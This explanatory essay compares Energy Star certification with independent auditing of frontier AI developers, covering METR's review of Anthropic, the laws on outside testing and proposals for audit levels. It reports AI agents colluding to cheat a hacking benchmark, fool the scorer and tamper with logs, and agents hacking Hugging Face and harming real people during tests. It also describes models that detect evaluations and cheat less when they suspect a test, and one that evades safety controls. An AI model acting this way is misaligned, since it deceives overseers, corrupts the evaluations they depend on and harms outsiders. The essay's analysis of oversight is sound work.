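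A more recent disagreement concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company's public August report described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just below two, and that the company thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

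This gap came from how Anthropic summarised an uncertain estimate, not from a different model or test. It matters because the estimate was so close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

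METR also made its own estimate. Its team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

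METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The index was Anthropic's version of one that Epoch AI had designed, so the outside estimate relied partly on the developer's data.

METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one, so on the simplest reading AI alone would have raised the pace to:

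1 + (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.7 times

That is below two. With the top of the confidence interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives about 2.4. The distinction matters because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, judged this risk partly by whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. People could accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether AI had caused such a doubling.

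AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most real work.

Readers also cannot check all of METR's reasoning, so they have to take much of its second opinion on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions.

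### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In August 2026, outside investigators examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

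*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working in a separate test environment, used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark they were taking. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with the logs.

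The investigators were adding detail to a known incident, so there was no published figure to overturn. But they showed how a benchmark score can be wrong even when the developer is honest. If the scorer had accepted the cheats, an honest company could have reported a high score for hacking skill that its agents had never used. To notice, outsiders would have needed the agents' records as well as the score.

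OpenAI set the period in scope as July 7 to 13, and the investigators focused mostly on that week. OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions, except any they noted in the report.

One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra of METR, later argued that verification is premature for much of AI safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the safety tests. The o3 case supports the first point. Epoch AI could retest "25 percent on FrontierMath" because the claim referred to a defined set of problems, whereas "the risk is low" gives a tester nothing comparable to measure. Capability testing is getting harder too. METR made the same complaint after evaluating public models, as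 the full title of a November post shows (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers how they use third parties to assess it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

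As enacted, the law does not require developers to have outsiders test their models, so a developer could comply by disclosing that none had. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments agreed at signing brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it relies on published frameworks and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and does not require an outside audit before release.

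Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but lets developers do this themselves. Article 92 allows the European Commission, in some circumstances, to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, contains the strongest requirement for outside testing. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to appoint qualified independent evaluators to test their most capable models. They can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. Companies that don't sign can try to show compliance in another way.

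In its September system card, Anthropic cites the California law and the EU code as rules that its compliance framework covers. It engages external evaluators under that framework. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is a pledge, so it gives no auditor a legal right of entry.

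## How far does the Energy Star lesson carry over to AI?

The Energy Star lesson carries over well to AI developers' benchmark scores, which outsiders can often retest, and less well to their safety claims. Independent checks worked for refrigerators because the government had already set a threshold and a test method, and anyone could buy the product. Most AI safety claims lack at least one of these three conditions.

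The table compares a refrigerator that may use up to 382 kilowatt-hours a year with two kinds of claim that AI developers make.

| | Refrigerator | AI benchmark score | AI safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical claim | Uses 382 kilowatt-hours or less | Solves 25% of a set of problems | The risk of serious harm is low |
| Threshold | Set by the government | None needed | Usually set by the developer |
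| Test procedure | One federal method | Fixed problems, but settings vary | Few agreed methods |
| Who tests | A recognised laboratory, sometimes the maker's own | The developer, then outsiders | Mostly the developer |
| Who pays | The brand owner | Each tester | Mostly the developer |
| Can outsiders buy and retest it? | Yes | Usually, after release | Only in part |
| What follows a failure | EPA can remove the label | Bad publicity | Mostly up to the developer |

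### What carries over

A report that nobody checks can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. Before 2011, the accuracy of most Energy Star labels depended on the honesty and care of the companies that applied for them. The accuracy of the internal results in a system card depends on the developer in the same way. Most of those results may well be accurate, as the labels on most self-certified electronics were, but a reader has no way to tell a careful developer's figures from a careless one's.

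LG's case is a better guide to what might go wrong in AI than GAO's gasoline-powered clock radio. GAO's fake firms had no customers and no reputation, whereas the leading AI developers are large, closely watched companies whose customers would soon notice if a model didn't exist. LG also had a lot to lose, but it followed a reading of the test procedure that favoured its refrigerators. An AI developer has similar room for choice when it decides how much computing power to allow per problem, which version of a model to test, or how to summarise an estimate that falls just short of a threshold.

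GAO's air cleaner showed that an outside check helps only if someone confirms it with the outside party, which readers of system cards often can't do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by researchers from more than two dozen organisations, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that developers sometimes use outside evaluators without naming them, and often don't say how those evaluators did their tests. Evaluators can solve much of this problem by publishing under their own names.

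Checks after release matter for AI too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release cannot be the main means of control, and that gradual release, monitoring during use, incident handling and repeated authorisation should carry more weight. Energy Star retests labelled products for much the same reason.

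An outside laboratory does the Energy Star retest, while AI developers usually monitor their own models in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment among the company's main methods. Such monitoring can catch problems that would never appear in an outside laboratory, but the results are still self-reported.

### Claims without a threshold

A certification body can compare a refrigerator's test result with a specification, but Brundage and colleagues say that auditors of the most capable AI systems have no universally accepted criteria detailed enough to use. An auditor and a developer may agree on every measurement, disagree about whether a risk is low, and have no rule to settle the disagreement.

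Even a claim with a number in it can be hard to check. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 got around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses during internal use. Suppose an outsider samples responses at random and finds no failures at all. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.01 percent, the outsider would need *n* responses, where:

0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 30,000

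Testing a refrigerator model takes four units at most, because the test measures typical energy use, which varies little between units, whereas AI safety tests often look for rare events. The 30,000 responses would also have to resemble the work that Anthropic's staff give the model, and only Anthropic has records of that work.

Testing an AI model's safeguards also differs from testing a refrigerator's electricity use because people try to trick models into helping with crimes, so the results depend on how skilled and persistent the testers are. If one team fails to break a safeguard in three weeks, a better team might still break it in a day.

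### A product that stays with its maker

Once a certification body has bought a refrigerator from a shop, the manufacturer can't alter it. AI customers usually buy access to a model that runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can change it overnight. Even without changing the underlying model, the developer can change its instructions, its filters, the tools it can use or the rules for passing a request to a different model. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They also found that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess them.

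The developer can also see an outsider's test questions, because they arrive on its servers, and it could train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on auditors' questions without permission. They also suggest that auditors plant distinctive data among the questions, which would later reveal whether a model had been trained on them. Energy Star never needed such precautions, because testing a refrigerator does not improve its results on later tests.

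Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download a copy and test it in private, as they could with a refrigerator bought from a shop. But the developer can't recall the copies if the tests go badly.

### Harm before release

Energy Star can leave its checks until a refrigerator is ready for sale, because a prototype in a factory wastes very little electricity. An AI model can do damage before its developer sells it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a check made only after the models went on sale would have come too late. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

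In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that misaligned models were more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's internal use than through customers' use. If that is right, an outsider who tests only what customers can buy will miss the setting where that risk is higher. The report did cover unreleased models and internal use, but Anthropic wrote it itself.

A company can also compensate people who bought a bad refrigerator, as LG did. No similar remedy exists if someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, or steals its weights and runs them without the safeguards. Carnahan and Phelps accepted self-declaration for products that do little harm or are easy to withdraw, and a dangerous model may meet neither condition. The case for checks before release is therefore stronger than it was for refrigerators, even though the checks are less reliable.

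### Models that recognise a test

When some televisions dimmed for the test video, DOE adopted a better test. AI models pose a harder problem because they can work out that someone is testing them. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

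AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave exactly as it otherwise would, and Anthropic asks Claude to do so. For its November system card, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where suspecting a test changed the model's behavior. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, the readings linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But in the card, Anthropic barely estimated whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, as cheema (2026)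 objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the good results.

In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs in an environment built to tempt it to cheat. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The result is tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work and a single environment. If it holds up, a test whose purpose was obvious would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating in that environment almost fivefold.

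Tests can also make models look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. This may be consistent with peralice's result, because the line added to Fable's prompt also hinted at what the test measured.

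An auditor could demand a wider margin if test results were always too favourable by about the same amount, but no fixed margin works when the error can go either way and changes with what the model thinks the test is for. Sending the model to a second laboratory won't help much either, since the model may recognise that test too. Apollo Research (2026) warns that the problem will become harder to detect, because it expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they recognise a test.

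A better approach is to compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. But developers alone hold most records of real use, so an independent auditor would need access to those records as well as to the model.

### Proposals for independent audits

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Fortune (2026) summarized its message as "AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework." Brundage explained in *The Launch of AVERI* that the think tank is trying to work out how to make outside audits effective and universal. It raised $7.5 million, some from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder.

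Its main proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much an auditor checked and how much they took on trust. The last column below applies the paper's description of each level to Energy Star.

| Level | What auditors do | Rough cost | What similar scrutiny would have caught at Energy Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Test one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Products that didn't exist, gross exaggerations |
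| 2. Moderate | Spend months rerunning some of the company's tests, interviewing staff and confirming that customers get the tested model | $1 million or more | Invented test results, if sampled; test units better than those on sale |
| 3. High | Monitor the whole company for years, with access to everything | Several million dollars a year | Later changes of parts, most deliberate concealment |
| 4. Very high | Use several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the computer hardware | Several million dollars a year | Elaborate deception of the auditors |

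Even a Level 1 audit would have stopped GAO's investigators, because the auditor would have asked for a working product. It might not have caught a manufacturer that measured 395 kilowatt-hours and reported 382, since Level 1 auditors run their own tests but don't have to repeat the company's. Level 2 auditors would have repeated some of the company's tests. They would also have found that LG tested its refrigerators with two heaters off, though they couldn't have settled whether the rules allowed it.

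The authors recommend Level 1 audits for all developers of the most capable AI and, soon, Level 2 audits for the leading ones. But they write that audits at these levels are less likely to detect fraud than honest mistakes. In January they considered Level 3 very difficult at best and Level 4 infeasible. METR's October assessment of Anthropic resembled a Level 2 audit in its length and its use of staff interviews.

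The proposal would also let auditors choose their own measures instead of just confirming the developer's. In Energy Star, an auditor with this freedom could have reported that televisions used more power at home than in the government's test. But two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same AI model, and readers couldn't easily compare developers.

Auditors would also examine the whole company. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the case for auditing organisations instead of individual models. An audit of a company's best-known product can be accurate and still miss a riskier model that only its staff use. EPA took a similar approach on a small scale when it tracked the manufacturers behind light bulb brands. Bad bulbs from one of the worst manufacturers still kept reaching shops, so finding a bad company is of limited use unless someone can stop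 it from releasing more products.

Audit findings would lapse when the developer made an important change to the system. That rule would have helped with a refrigerator whose maker switched compressors, if the auditor found out. For AI, there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count.

Brundage and colleagues also want one body to accredit auditors and another to oversee them, the second modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Accreditation would have exposed GAO's invented laboratory but not the air cleaner, because the laboratory in that case was genuine. They also want to move away from auditors who depend on payment from the companies they audit, and call for progress by the end of 2026, but they leave open who should pay instead.

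No law yet requires developers to do most of this, so AVERI hopes that business customers and insurers will demand audits, according to The Decoder. Energy Star shows that such pressure can work, since many manufacturers felt they couldn't sell without the label. But the retailers and governments that insisted on the label before 2010 didn't check whether it was accurate, and their demand made a false label more valuable. Insurers have a better reason to check, because they may have to pay if a developer's claim is wrong. So far, though, some insurers have preferred not to cover harm from AI at all.

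In October, AISI made a more modest proposal to work with developers on best practice that could later feed into formal technical standards. It wrote that it was not seeking to impose requirements. This alone would have caught nothing at Energy Star, where refrigerators had always had a standard test method but nobody to confirm the results. But AI is also short of good test methods, and an auditor can't do much without them.

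### The case against relying on auditors

Developers know their models best because they have the training data, the records of real use and the staff who built the system. Outsiders could not have done Hsu and Arnesen's comparison without OpenAI's help, and an auditor who visits for three weeks may miss problems that an employee would spot quickly. This is a good reason to let developers run tests, as Energy Star lets manufacturers test refrigerators in their own laboratories. It is a weaker reason to let them make the final decision, because a developer's expertise doesn't reduce its interest in releasing the model.

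Outside evaluators are also scarce. If a refrigerator laboratory closes for a month, manufacturers can use another, but few organisations could replace AISI. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations after its AI agents took action against real people during a test. It reported the incident in August and could resume most of its work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident also shows that outside testing can cause harm.

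Strict rules on independence would make the shortage worse. Many experts are former employees of AI developers or own shares in them. In other fields, an auditor's independence typically comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An auditor that worked only for leading AI developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15 percent, and there may not be seven such developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit.

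Money is less of an obstacle. A Level 1 audit would cost at least 200 times as much as EPA paid to test a computer or monitor, but a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend only about 0.1 percent of it on a $600,000 audit. The risk to developers' secrets may be a bigger obstacle. Deep audits require access to material that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal. By January, researchers had tested one promising system for protecting both sides, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

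Early standards could also lock in bad tests. DOE kept both its refrigerator test and its television test for years after new designs had made them unreliable. AI changes much faster than televisions, so a developer that had to pass an official test might spend years optimising its models for something that no longer mattered. Letting auditors choose their own methods reduces this danger but makes their results harder to compare. Cotra's view that verification is premature for much of AI safety is most persuasive on this point, because requiring a test is useful only if passing it is evidence of safety.

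Finally, an audit can reassure people who should still be worried. Financial auditors have long struggled with the public's belief that a clean audit proves there is no fraud, but Enron and Wirecard both had auditors. In Brundage and colleagues' example of a Level 1 finding, an auditor tests a system for three weeks and reports no evidence that it can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. A busy customer may remember only that the system passed an audit. Energy Star's label had the same weakness when nearly every computer qualified for it.

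The assurance levels are meant to prevent this by stating how much the auditor checked. They may work for insurers and regulators, who have reason to read the details, but probably work less well for everyone else. Some of the proposal's authors also work for organisations that could be paid to carry out audits, including Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. Like the developers, they have an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make them wrong.
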